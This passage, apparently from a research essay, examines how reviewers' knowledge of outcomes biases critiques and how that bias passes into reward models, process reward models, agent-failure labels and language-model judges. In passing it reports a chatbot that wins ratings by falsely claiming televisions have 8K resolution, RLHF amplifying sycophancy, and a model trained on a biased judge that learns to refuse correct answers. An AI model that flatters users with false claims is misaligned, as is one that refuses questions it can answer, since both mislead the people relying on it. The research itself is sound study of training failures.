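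A separate reply is that the reviewer of the chest pain case needed the heart attack to tell which reading of the findings was right, while the physician had to choose without it. If a competent reviewer with the full file would have estimated 2.75% beforehand, it is unfair to judge the physician as though she should have estimated 4.6%. Hedden anticipates part of this reply, arguing that people's confidence usually follows their evidence, so learning the outcome should also raise our estimate of how confident the decision maker was. That is a good reason for a juror to suspect that a specialist saw a danger the juror missed, but a weak one when the reviewer has the same training and information as the physician.

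People may also change their judgment of a decision for reasons unrelated to evidence. The review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) lists selective memory, motivation, and a tendency to assume that an outcome was likely because it is easy to understand. In *Improving Jurors' Evaluations of Auditors in Negligence Cases*, Kadous (2001) proposed that jurors treat their distress at a bad outcome as a sign that the auditor is to blame. If she is right, a juror's verdict would depend on how upsetting the losses were, even when their size revealed nothing about the audit.

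The experiments on jurors only partly separate these explanations. In *Outcome information and the evaluation of auditor performance* (2002), a study of 71 people acting as jurors, the outcome affected ratings through the way jurors interpreted the trial evidence. This fits both Hedden's view of how rational jurors would behave and Fischhoff's view of how biased ones would. In the dissertation *Juror decision-making in professional liability cases*, outcome information changed jurors' views of how much work an auditor should do in general. That is harder to defend, because one failed company is little evidence about what every audit requires. The dissertation concludes that the outcome effects it found were biased.

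Hedden warns that hiding outcomes from jurors, or training people to resist their influence, may make judgments less accurate. His argument shows that knowing the outcome should often affect a judgment, but it doesn't justify recording a particular fault from the outcome alone. If the reviewer of the 120 failed decisions marked every one as negligent, 90 of those annotations would be wrong. A 25% chance of negligence is a good reason to search a file more carefully, and any criticism should then rest on what the reviewer finds.

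## How the distortion passes from critiques into a reward model

Because a reward model learns from thousands of reviews, some of the good and bad luck in individual cases cancels out. But if reviewers know how their cases ended, the learned scores also depend on which cases the reviewers received, and collecting more reviews of the same kind doesn't remove that dependence.

### A model of the learned score

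The following model is an illustration and does not describe any real system. Suppose reviewer $i$ gives a decision the rating

$$R_i = q + b\,o + e_i,$$

where $q$ is decision quality, $o$ is 1 if the case ended badly and 0 if it ended well, $b$ is the change in the rating that a bad outcome causes, and $e_i$ is the reviewer's random error, which averages zero. If reviewers are harsher after bad outcomes, $b$ is negative. The model treats the whole outcome effect as bias, which is right only if the file contains everything the decision maker knew.

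The developer gives the reward model the text of the decision, $d$, and leaves out the outcome. If training minimizes the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, the best prediction for a given text is the average of its ratings. Averaging the equation over the reviewed cases gives the learned score

$$\hat r(d) = q(d) + b\,E[o \mid d, \text{reviewed}].$$

Since $o$ is 0 or 1, its average is the share of reviewed cases that ended badly. The random error has disappeared, but $b$ remains, and adding more reviewers who know the outcome would not remove it.

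The extra term does harm when the reviewed cases of one plan failed more often than those of an equally good plan, because the first plan then scores lower. If the share of bad outcomes were the same for every decision, all scores would fall by the same amount. That would do little harm, since a reward model affects training only through the differences between scores.

The same formula applies to written critiques. If a developer turned each criticism by the supervisors in van Sassen's study into an error annotation, the average number of annotations per case would be 1.80 plus 0.55 times the share of cases that ended badly.

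Machine-learning researchers have studied similar problems under other names. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, and shows that least-squares regression learns the average over it, as in the formula above. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reaches a similar result for raters' stress. The effects of stress average out if they are independent and centered on a stable preference, but a persistent shift in one direction remains even when raters work independently. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and has no data on how stress affects real ratings.

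### Which cases get reviewed

The selection of cases can greatly affect average approval. In the Dutch abdominal pain case, approval of the care was 44% after a bad outcome and 88% after a good one, so if a fraction $p$ of the reviewed cases ended badly, average approval is $88 - 44p$ percent.

Each case's ordinary rate of bad outcomes in the table comes from estimates that Plaum and colleagues collected from physicians who read the case without its ending. For abdominal pain, these estimates averaged 15%.

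| Case | No outcome known | Ordinary mix of outcomes | Half ended badly | All ended badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 84% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| Trauma (below-average care) | 31% | 32% | 26% | 9% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 8% | 15% | 15% | 5% |

For abdominal pain, when reviewers see an ordinary mix of cases, their average verdict is within three points of the verdict given without outcome knowledge, even though every reviewer is biased. Reviewing only failures lowers the average by 40 points, so most of the distortion comes from the choice of cases.

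A hospital can reach the 50% column without ignoring its successes. If it reviews every case that ended badly and a fraction $f$ of the others, the share of bad outcomes among the reviewed cases is

$$\frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.85f},$$

which is one half when $f$ is about 18%.

The chest pain case differs because physicians mostly erred by rating poor care too highly when the patient did well. A file with an ordinary mix of outcomes nearly doubles that care's approval, while a file of only bad outcomes gives almost the right approval, so no single mix is best for every decision.

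The selection of cases for review can even hide the difference between good and bad care. If the reviewed abdominal pain cases all ended badly and the reviewed trauma cases all ended well, their approval rates would be 44% and 43%. Among physicians who read no outcome, the rates were 84% and 31%.

These calculations assume that reviewers of real files react as the surveyed physicians did. The ordinary rates are also physicians' guesses rather than counts of patients.

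### Larger panels and repeated agreement

Adding reviewers can increase the distortion if the developer keeps only the majority verdict. Suppose everyone on a panel knows that the patient with abdominal pain did badly, so each reviewer has a 44% chance of calling the care adequate. The majority would call it adequate about 27% of the time on a panel of 25, and only about 11% of the time on a panel of 101. A large panel that didn't know the outcome would almost always call the care adequate.

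*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves a general version of this for groups of models that vote on a label. The consensus is wrong only where at least half of the voters share an error, so biases that differ from voter to voter don't make it wrong.

Asking for more judgments before accepting a label can add false confidence. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a system that treats the judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if the reviewers share a persistent bias. Suppose the system starts with even odds that a label is right and assumes each reviewer is right 80% of the time. Three reviewers who agree would raise the odds to 64 to 1. If all three were reacting to the same death, their agreement might be worth no more than one opinion, which would raise the odds to only 4 to 1.

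### Scores and comparisons

Many reward models learn from choices between two plans instead of from scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the usual method of learning from these choices ranks plans by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A plan's Borda count is the average probability that a reviewer prefers it to another plan.

Training a reward model on comparisons instead of scores changes the effect of outcome knowledge, because a comparison records which plan reviewers rated higher but not by how much. Suppose plan A deserves a 4.0 and gets it after a good outcome, but reviewers give it 1.0 after a bad one. Plan B deserves a 3.5 and always gets it, because all its reviewed cases ended well. If 20% of plan A's reviewed cases ended badly, its average score is 3.4, so a model trained on scores wrongly ranks B higher. A model trained on comparisons ranks A higher, because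 A is rated above B in 80% of them. If 60% of plan A's reviewed cases ended badly, both models wrongly rank B higher.

Comparisons therefore limit the influence of a few very harsh reviews, but they give no protection once failures make up most of the reviewed cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that comparisons and average scores produce the same ranking if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Outcome knowledge breaks this condition whenever some plans fail more often than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of the average scores from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

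The Borda result assumes infinite comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes. Real reward models are trained on a small sample of comparisons and have to generalize from it.

### Luck and random label errors

Even if the cases are chosen fairly, luck averages out only if the reward model is trained on enough cases of similar decisions. Suppose two equally good plans each have a 15% chance of a bad outcome, and each is tried on one patient. About a quarter of the time, exactly one patient does badly, and reviewers favor the plan whose patient did well.

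With an outcome effect of 44 points, luck typically moves a plan's average rating by about 16 points if the rating comes from a single case, and by about three points if it comes from 25 cases. Having 25 reviewers rate a single case would still leave the effect of luck at about 16 points. Written plans are rarely identical, so the reward model has to pool the results of similar plans.

Researchers disagree on how much random errors matter. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomized scored 0.804 on a test of whether it preferred the better response. It scored 0.757 with half the labels randomized and 0.532 with all of them randomized, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

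*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports greater harm from reversing 30% of the preferences. A language model trained on the resulting reward model had a win rate of 48.7%, against 74.3% for one trained with clean labels. The harm may be greater partly because a reversed label is always wrong, while a randomized one may be right by chance. This experiment also measured the language model after further training, which gives reward model errors more opportunity to do damage.

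Outcome knowledge also causes errors that are not random in this sense. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) distinguishes errors that depend only on the correct label from errors that also depend on the case's features. Outcome knowledge can produce the second kind, since it changed the Dutch physicians' ratings more for good care than for poor care.

More data may not fix such errors. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves that, in the worst case, a classifier trained only on noisy labels has an error at least proportional to the average rate of wrong labels. Doing better requires some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data.

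### Records that reveal the result

A developer may leave out the outcome field and still reveal the outcome in the text. For example, a discharge plan might come with a later note that the patient returned by ambulance. The reward model can then learn to use the outcome, which makes it better at predicting the reviewer's rating but worse at judging the plan.

A model given the result learns $q + b\,o$, so its mean squared error as a measure of decision quality is $b^2p$. A model not given the result learns $q + b\,p$, with a mean squared error of $b^2p^2$. If 15% of cases end badly, these errors are $0.15b^2$ and $0.0225b^2$, so hiding the result removes 85% of the error. If every reviewed case ended badly, hiding the result would not reduce the error.

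This is a special case of a theorem in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024), which studies models trained on a substitute for what the developer wants to predict, such as arrests in place of crimes. If two people have the same arrest record and only one lives in a heavily policed area, that person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer crimes. Adding neighborhood as an input can therefore improve predictions of arrests and worsen predictions of crime.

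Under the theorem's conditions, developers should omit a feature if, given the other inputs, it predicts the substitute and the true target in opposite directions or is unrelated to the true target. A patient's death is unrelated in this sense if the file already contains everything relevant to decision quality. If the file leaves something out, the death may be fair evidence about the decision, and the theorem no longer guarantees that omitting it will help.

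Removing the outcome from the text doesn't remove its effect on the critiques. Reviewers may demand information that was available only later. For example, a reviewer who knows that a patient's appendix perforated may write that the physician "should have recognized the perforation", even though there was no sign of it at discharge. The plan doesn't show which patients would later have a perforation, so the reward model can only learn that reviewers often criticized sending similar patients home. A process reward model would penalize the discharge step, even for patients whom the physician was right to send home.

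### Selective labels

Researchers use the term "selective labels" when an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. For example, a hospital learns the result of an invasive test only for the patients its physicians chose to test. The literature review in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) found the problem in fields including medical diagnosis and financial auditing.

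Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that selection can reverse what a model learns. They trained three models to predict from electrocardiograms which patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery. The electrocardiograms came from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. Among catheterized patients, the models ranked a patient who received one of these procedures above one who did not 74% to 77% of the time.

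The researchers then applied the models to patients who had received neither catheterization nor a stress test. Given one patient who had a major cardiac event within 30 days and one who didn't, the models ranked the first higher only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how physicians choose whom to test. They send a patient with an unremarkable electrocardiogram for catheterization mainly when something else, such as symptoms or a blood test, worries them. Among tested patients, an unremarkable electrocardiogram can therefore accompany disease, and the models learn to treat it as a sign of disease. In simulations, the reversal occurred only with both selective testing and disease that the electrocardiogram couldn't detect. The evidence from patients is less clear, because a cardiac event is an imperfect sign of the disease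 the models were meant to detect.

Hindsight played no part in that study, so selection can mislead a model even when reviewers are unbiased. This calls for a correction to the scoring model, which assumed that the text fixes decision quality. If a hospital reviews a sensible-looking plan only after a nurse complains about something missing from the record, the reviewed plans may really be worse than similar plans it never reviews. The learned score is then

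$$\hat r(d) = E[q \mid d, \text{reviewed}] + b\,E[o \mid d, \text{reviewed}],$$

and selection affects both terms.

Reweighting the cases can help if the developer knows how they were selected. In the simulations by Schubert and colleagues, weights based on the true selection probabilities prevented the reversal, but weights based only on the model's input did not. A hospital that reviewed every failed abdominal pain case and 18% of the successful ones could count each success about 5.7 times, which would raise the average approval from 66% back to 81%. Reweighting would not remove the reviewers' bias, and a hospital that reviewed only failures would have no successes to reweight.

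Developers often won't know the true probabilities. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels, even if the data include everything that influenced the selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains only a range of possible answers if the person who selected the cases saw more than the algorithm does. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences in how people select cases, since a case that one committee ignores may resemble one that another reviews. But it describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as too strong.

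### Extra tests or fewer

The results that reviewers see determine whether a reward model trained on such reviews favors caution. Suppose two plans for abdominal pain, one with a scan and one without, both deserve a 4 out of 5, and a bad outcome lowers a rating by 1.5 points. Reviewers hear about missed appendicitis but rarely about harm from an unnecessary scan. If 60% of the reviewed cases without a scan ended badly, and 10% of those with one, the reward model learns to score the plan without a scan 3.10 and the plan with one 3.85, so it favors scanning by 0.75 points.

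Other reviewers mainly see the cost of checking. An audit supervisor soon learns that an investigation went over budget and found nothing, but may never learn of a misstatement that nobody looked for. A reward model trained on the supervisor's ratings could favor fewer checks, but only if the supervisor rated fruitless investigations lower than not investigating at all. The experiments on auditors do not establish whether supervisors do this.

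Lending offers a clearer example of one-sided results. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes advising a microlender whose data showed whether approved borrowers repaid, but not whether refused applicants would have. Reviewers of such files would see bad approvals but never bad refusals, and a reward model trained on their critiques would probably favor refusing loans. This is an inference from the scoring model, since D'Amour was discussing how to evaluate lending systems, not how to train them.

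Training a language model on the learned scores can enlarge the difference. A common method rewards high scores but penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. If all plans with a scan score $g$ points higher than all plans without one, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the method in its ideal form multiplies the odds of a scan by $e^{g/\beta}$. With a gap of 0.75 and a penalty of 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5. A language model that originally recommended a scan in 20% of its drafts would recommend one in 53% after training.

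In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the same process for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when they are wrong. They show that, to a first approximation, whether sycophancy increases or decreases depends on whether agreeable responses earn a higher average reward than others. In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and caused the model's behavior to drift in every configuration.

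The reward model may also exaggerate a weak tendency in its training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined training data in which people chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained it. On new pairs written to differ mainly in jargon, reward models trained on this data disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. People had favored responses formatted as lists more strongly, at 65.5%, yet there the reward models disagreed with the majority only about 15% of the time. A small preference for extra tests in the labels might therefore grow in the reward model, but nobody can calculate by how much from the labels alone.

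### Why ordinary checks miss the distortion

Developers usually test a reward model on labels they kept out of training. If the reviewers who wrote those labels also knew how the decisions turned out, a model that repeats their errors will pass. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether a model can replace human annotators, describes this as a limitation of every test that uses human labels as its reference.

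Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial check, a method that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range can reveal hidden context. They tried the method on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. The responses explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness labels and 77% in the harmlessness labels, but 53% when the two were combined.

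A mixture of good and bad outcomes might also widen the range of ratings, but a wide range does not show which hidden variable caused it. Checking the range would also fail where the distortion is greatest. If every reviewed case ended badly, the outcomes would lower all the ratings without making them more varied.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone cannot reveal biased labels, because a difference between groups may be real. Finding such labels may take a planned experiment. A developer could measure $b$ directly by giving matched vignettes to its own annotators and leaving out the ending for one group.

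## What annotators of AI training data know about the result

In most projects that describe their labeling in detail, the people who judged a model's reasoning knew the correct answer or knew that the attempt had failed. Few of these projects measured whether this knowledge changed the labels. The most detailed records come from mathematics, where annotators also have the strongest reason to consult the answer.

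### Step labels in mathematics

Annotators who label data for a process reward model usually read a solution line by line until they find the first mistake. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave annotators the problem, a full reference solution and the model's attempt. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if the model would have had to undo it to reach the correct solution. Under the second condition, annotators judged a step partly by where it led. *AutoPRM* (2024) used nearly the same definition, and its annotators also saw the standard solution.

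For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI built PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 labels for the steps in 75,000 solutions. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The team supplied the answers because they can help annotators notice their own misunderstandings, and withheld the reference solutions so that annotators wouldn't favor one route to the answer. For most of the data, an annotator stopped at the first step that deserved a negative label.

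The team also used the final answer to choose which solutions people would read. The team wanted to correct the reward model where it was most likely to be wrong, so in the main phase they picked solutions that the current model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 13.2% of the solutions from this phase ended in a correct answer, although 74.1% of the labeled steps were correct. After a few dozen solutions, an annotator would have learned to expect a mistake, much like a hospital reviewer who reads only the files of patients who died.

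Lightman and colleagues did not compare annotators who had the answer with annotators who lacked it, so we don't know how having the answer affected the labels in PRM800K. They did test their method of selecting solutions, and found that selecting convincing wrong answers made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. Human labels were too expensive for this test, so they used labels from a large process reward model. That model was trained on labels from people who knew the answers, so the test could not have exposed a bias those people shared.

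The labels were useful. On more than 200 questions from recent science exams and mathematics competitions, the process reward model picked a correct solution from 100 attempts at each question 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final results. Annotators who had not seen the answers might have produced better labels, or worse ones if they often misread the problems.

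### Why a known answer is stronger evidence than a patient's outcome

A wrong answer in mathematics nearly always means that the solution contains a mistake, whereas a patient can die after faultless care. Correct steps can't lead from the stated problem to a wrong result, so the exceptions are faults in the answer key or in the program that compares answers.

Suppose half of a set of solutions contain a mistake, 80% of those end in a wrong answer, and the answer check wrongly rejects one sound solution in 1,000. An answer is then 800 times as likely to be marked wrong if the solution is flawed as if it is sound, so a "wrong" mark raises the odds of a mistake from even to 800 to 1. This likelihood ratio was only 3 in the earlier example of negligent and careful decisions.

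The annotator of a mathematics problem can also see everything the solver could see, because it is all in the problem statement. A reviewer of a hospital file may not have all the information the doctor had. A mathematics problem also has a fixed answer, whereas patients with the same findings and the same advice may have different outcomes.

A right answer is weaker evidence about the reasoning than a wrong one. In the same example, about one in six solutions with a right answer contains a mistake, and an annotator who checks less carefully after seeing the right answer will overlook it. A wrong answer shows that the solution contains a mistake but not where it is, so an annotator who can't find the mistake may blame a valid but clumsy step.

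Steps in a mathematical solution can be labeled without looking at the result. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and marks the first step that the checker rejects. Under this method, a true but unjustified step counts as a mistake. ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution, counts a missing justification as a mistake only if it affects the solution's validity. The *LeanPRM* researchers think this difference explains most of the gap between their model's verdicts and the benchmark's, but they haven't tested this directly.

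Labels from a proof checker can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the mathematics of a step is sound, but the step gets a negative label because its Lean version names a standard result in a form that the software library doesn't accept. Hindsight didn't cause that error, and knowing the final answer might have helped someone catch it.

### Scoring a step by what follows it

Human step labels are expensive, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with a calculation based on results. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, a language model called the completer starts from the step and finishes the solution $N$ times, with $N = 8$ in their experiments. If the completed solutions give the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the step gets one of two scores:

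$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the soft score is 0.25 and the hard score is 1. Math-Shepherd's reward models used the hard score.

This method judges a step by its results, but it is fairer than judging from a single case. It is like sending the same patient home from hospital eight times and counting the recoveries. Repetition removes much of the luck, but the score still depends on how good the completer is. If a correct step comes early in a hard problem and the completer succeeds from there in only 10% of attempts, there is a 43% chance that all eight attempts fail and the step is counted as a mistake. If a step contains a slip that the completer corrects in 20% of attempts, there is an 83% chance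 that at least one of the eight succeeds and the step is counted as correct.

Wang and colleagues accepted some noise of this kind because the labels still improved the models they trained. Further training with Math-Shepherd raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small language model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems, while a reward model that scored only whole solutions raised it to 81.8%.

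Researchers still use such labels. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) applied them to a model that writes software tests. People checked 450 of the labels and corrected 46, or about 10%. They may have been less likely to object because they were reviewing existing labels rather than labeling the steps from scratch.

### What labels based on results teach a reward model

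Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained process reward models on labels from three sources: continuations like Math-Shepherd's, a language model that judged each step directly, and the human annotators of PRM800K. They tested the models in two ways. In the first, the reward model picks the best of eight solutions and is scored only on whether that solution's final answer is correct. In the second, ProcessBench, it has to find the first mistaken step or conclude that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the success rates on flawed and on correct solutions.

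| Source of step labels | Labeled solutions | Picks with a right answer | Finding mistakes (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (the team's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The human labels were clearly the best for finding mistakes, although there were fewer of them. On the final-answer test they came third, behind the team's own continuation labels, but all four results were within two points of each other. Choosing the most common of the eight answers beat all four, at 66.2%. A developer who checked only final answers would see little difference between the labels, and might choose a set that trains a model poorly to find mistakes.

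Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' explanation is that continuations measure whether a solution can still succeed, rather than whether the current step is correct. When they compared the continuation labels with the language-model judge's labels, the two agreed on the location of the error in only about 40% of the solutions.

Their results also allow a more direct check for something like outcome bias, because some of the flawed solutions in ProcessBench reach the right answer. If a right answer makes a reward model more likely to miss mistakes, the model should find mistakes less often in these solutions than in flawed solutions generally. The table gives both rates for three sets of problems, first for all flawed solutions and then for those with a right answer.

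| Process reward model | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by the team on Math-Shepherd's data | 18.9% / 9.6% | 7.4% / 4.3% | 4.0% / 1.2% |
| Math-Shepherd's own model | 18.0% / 12.8% | 15.0% / 13.7% | 14.2% / 14.7% |
| Trained by the team on PRM800K | 48.0% / 50.0% | 35.7% / 31.7% | 29.8% / 28.2% |

The model trained on human labels found mistakes about as often when the answer was right as when it was wrong, which is some reassurance about PRM800K, whose annotators knew the answers. The team's model trained on Math-Shepherd's data found mistakes at most about half as often when the answer was right. But Math-Shepherd's own model, which learned from the same kind of labels, shows a clear gap only on the MATH problems, so the labels can't be the whole explanation. The groups of solutions with right answers are also small, at 94, 161 and 259.

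A process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, can also end up rating solutions mainly by their final answers. Developers usually multiply the step scores or take the lowest, so the lowest-scoring step largely determines how a solution ranks. In four publicly available models, the lowest-scoring step was the last one in more than 40% of responses, and the last step normally contains the answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the common practice of tuning these models on final-answer tests. Some of those last steps may have contained real errors, but the team's own released models gave the last step the lowest score much less often.

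### Failed runs of AI agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions such as browsing websites or running code. When several agents work together and fail, their developers want to know which one went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for this purpose, Who&When, with 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems.

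In their definition, a mistake is decisive if correcting it, and carrying on correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Three experts read the logs to apply this definition, and their guideline required them to name one responsible agent and one mistaken step. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to choose the one whose mistake was most serious. If none had made an obvious mistake, the experts still had to choose one.

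That rule doesn't allow for a sensible decision that failed. An agent might search the most promising website for a fact that turns out not to be there. The experts checked whether the site lacked the information or the agent had overlooked it, but they had to blame an agent in either case. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead set aside 12 of its 100 failed runs because the agent's behavior had not caused the failure, and labeled the steps that contributed to failure in the other 88. If the same share held in Who&When, about 22 of its 184 labels would be for failures the agent didn't cause. This is only a rough estimate because the tasks differ.

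The three experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed the uncertain ones until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. Zhang, Yin and colleagues report some disagreement before these discussions but no coefficient of agreement such as kappa, and the final consensus doesn't show how often the experts would have agreed independently. All three knew that every run had failed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues don't say whether the experts also saw the correct answers, and the effect of what the experts knew on their labels remains unmeasured.

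The team did vary what machine critics knew by asking GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to find the responsible agent and the mistaken step with and without the correct answer to the task. GPT-4o read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table shows how often its answers matched the human labels for the systems that an algorithm had assembled.

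| Method | Agent, without answer | Agent, with answer | Step, without answer | Step, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1% | 54.3% | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| One step at a time | 26.0% | 35.2% | 15.3% | 25.5% |
| Repeated halving | 30.1% | 44.1% | 16.6% | 24.0% |
| Random guess | 29.1% | 29.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

The answer helped in most comparisons, sometimes a great deal. Without it, all three methods did worse than random guessing at finding the mistaken step in the algorithm-built systems. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the answer helped in every case, but their figures contain two small exceptions. One is in the first row of the table, and the other is from a hand-designed system, where reading one step at a time found 8.8% of the mistaken steps without the answer and 7.0% with it.

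GPT-4o's gains when given the answer could come from greater accuracy or from picking up the annotators' hindsight, because the score measures agreement with people who had judged every log as a failure. The gains therefore don't show that the answer made GPT-4o a fairer critic. A test for outcome bias would also need successful runs with the same early steps, which the dataset lacks.

### Datasets with planted errors

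A larger successor, Who&When Pro, avoids the need to guess the cause of a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), Liu and colleagues started from successful runs, inserted one controlled error into each, and kept the runs that then failed. The cause is therefore known for all 12,326 runs. Emerson's trial of peer review similarly used errors that the researchers had planted. However, *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of the Who&When Pro runs have more than one acceptable answer.

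A run's result still determines whether its error gets into the dataset. The researchers discarded runs in which the inserted error did no harm, either because a later agent caught it or because the task happened not to depend on it. A critic trained on the rest would see careless steps only when they led to failure. Who&When Pro is therefore better suited to identifying what caused a failure than to identifying which steps were poor decisions.

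AgentProcessBench comes closer to the second question. According to *CatchBench* (2026), it labels 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect, and its annotators agreed 89.1% of the time. But the benchmark presents the complete run, so anyone judging an early step can see what happened afterward. The anesthesiologists who reviewed malpractice claims agreed more often about permanent injuries than about temporary ones. High agreement between annotators could likewise come partly from their shared knowledge of how the run ended.

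### Language models as critics

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' work, and these judges can also rely on the result. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests automated judges for known biases, including "fallacy oversight," in which a judge ignores logical errors in the reasoning and considers only whether the final result is correct. This resembles crediting a physician for a lucky recovery, except that in mathematics the judge could check the evidence it ignores, while a physician's reviewer may have nothing more to check.

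Judges agree more easily about answers than about reasoning. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches documents to answer questions, and compared some of the labels with those of a more advanced model. Agreement was high on steps that gave an answer (kappa 0.82), moderate on searches (0.52) and close to chance on reasoning (0.12). Reasoning steps made up only 10% of the sample, and *PRO-Step* attributes the low figure to the subjectivity of deciding whether a thought adds anything useful. Zwaan's physicians also had trouble agreeing when they tried to name the biases in a colleague's diagnosis. Knowledge of the result can influence judges more when they have so little shared basis for a judgment.

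To test a language model directly for outcome bias, an experimenter can give it the same decision with different endings. This is easier than testing people, because the experimenter can start a new conversation for each version, so the model can't remember its earlier rating and try to be consistent with it. Human ratings of Baron and Hershey's bypass case are available for comparison in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people that researchers can use to build models of them. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the physician's decision 1.66 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died. The printed question appears to pair the success with an 8% risk of death and the failure with a 2% risk, which would mean that people gave the safer operation the lower rating.

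*Lessons from Luck* (2026) examines whether the lessons a language model writes after one decision let luck in that outcome affect an agent's next decision. It cites Baron and Hershey's paper and a 2026 study of hindsight bias in clinical reasoning, which concerns how exposure to future data affects language models' judgment. Such lessons can do harm even without a reward model. For example, an agent that advises on chest pain might make a sound decision to send a low-risk patient home, then learn that the patient had a heart attack. If it then writes itself a rule to admit everyone with chest pain, its next decisions will be worse.

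Once a judge has a consistent bias, a few verdicts can be enough to pass it on. Yue (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small language models to answer factual questions or refuse to answer, using rewards from various judges. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized that answer for that question only. But one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. When Yue changed only those 12 verdicts by hand, refusals rose from 5% to 90%. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss.

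Yue's result did not involve knowledge of outcomes, but critics who know how cases ended could produce errors with the same structure. If every reviewed case of early discharge ended badly, the harsh verdicts would all fall on one kind of decision. Yue's result suggests that a model might learn to avoid that decision from very few examples, at least when the examples are as similar to each other as questions about capitals.

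### Feedback after simulated consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) argues for giving evaluators more knowledge of results. In ordinary training from human feedback, people often rate a chatbot's advice as soon as the conversation ends, before they have acted on it, so a chatbot can earn high ratings by raising false hopes. In one example, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. A model trained on immediate feedback claims that two of the three available sets have it, though neither does. A model trained on feedback given after the simulated purchase tells the customer that none of the sets has it.

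The method is called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the user would do and what would follow, and the evaluator rates the advice only then. The reasoning behind it can be written in simplified form as

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = E_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = E_{s \sim P}[U(s)],$$

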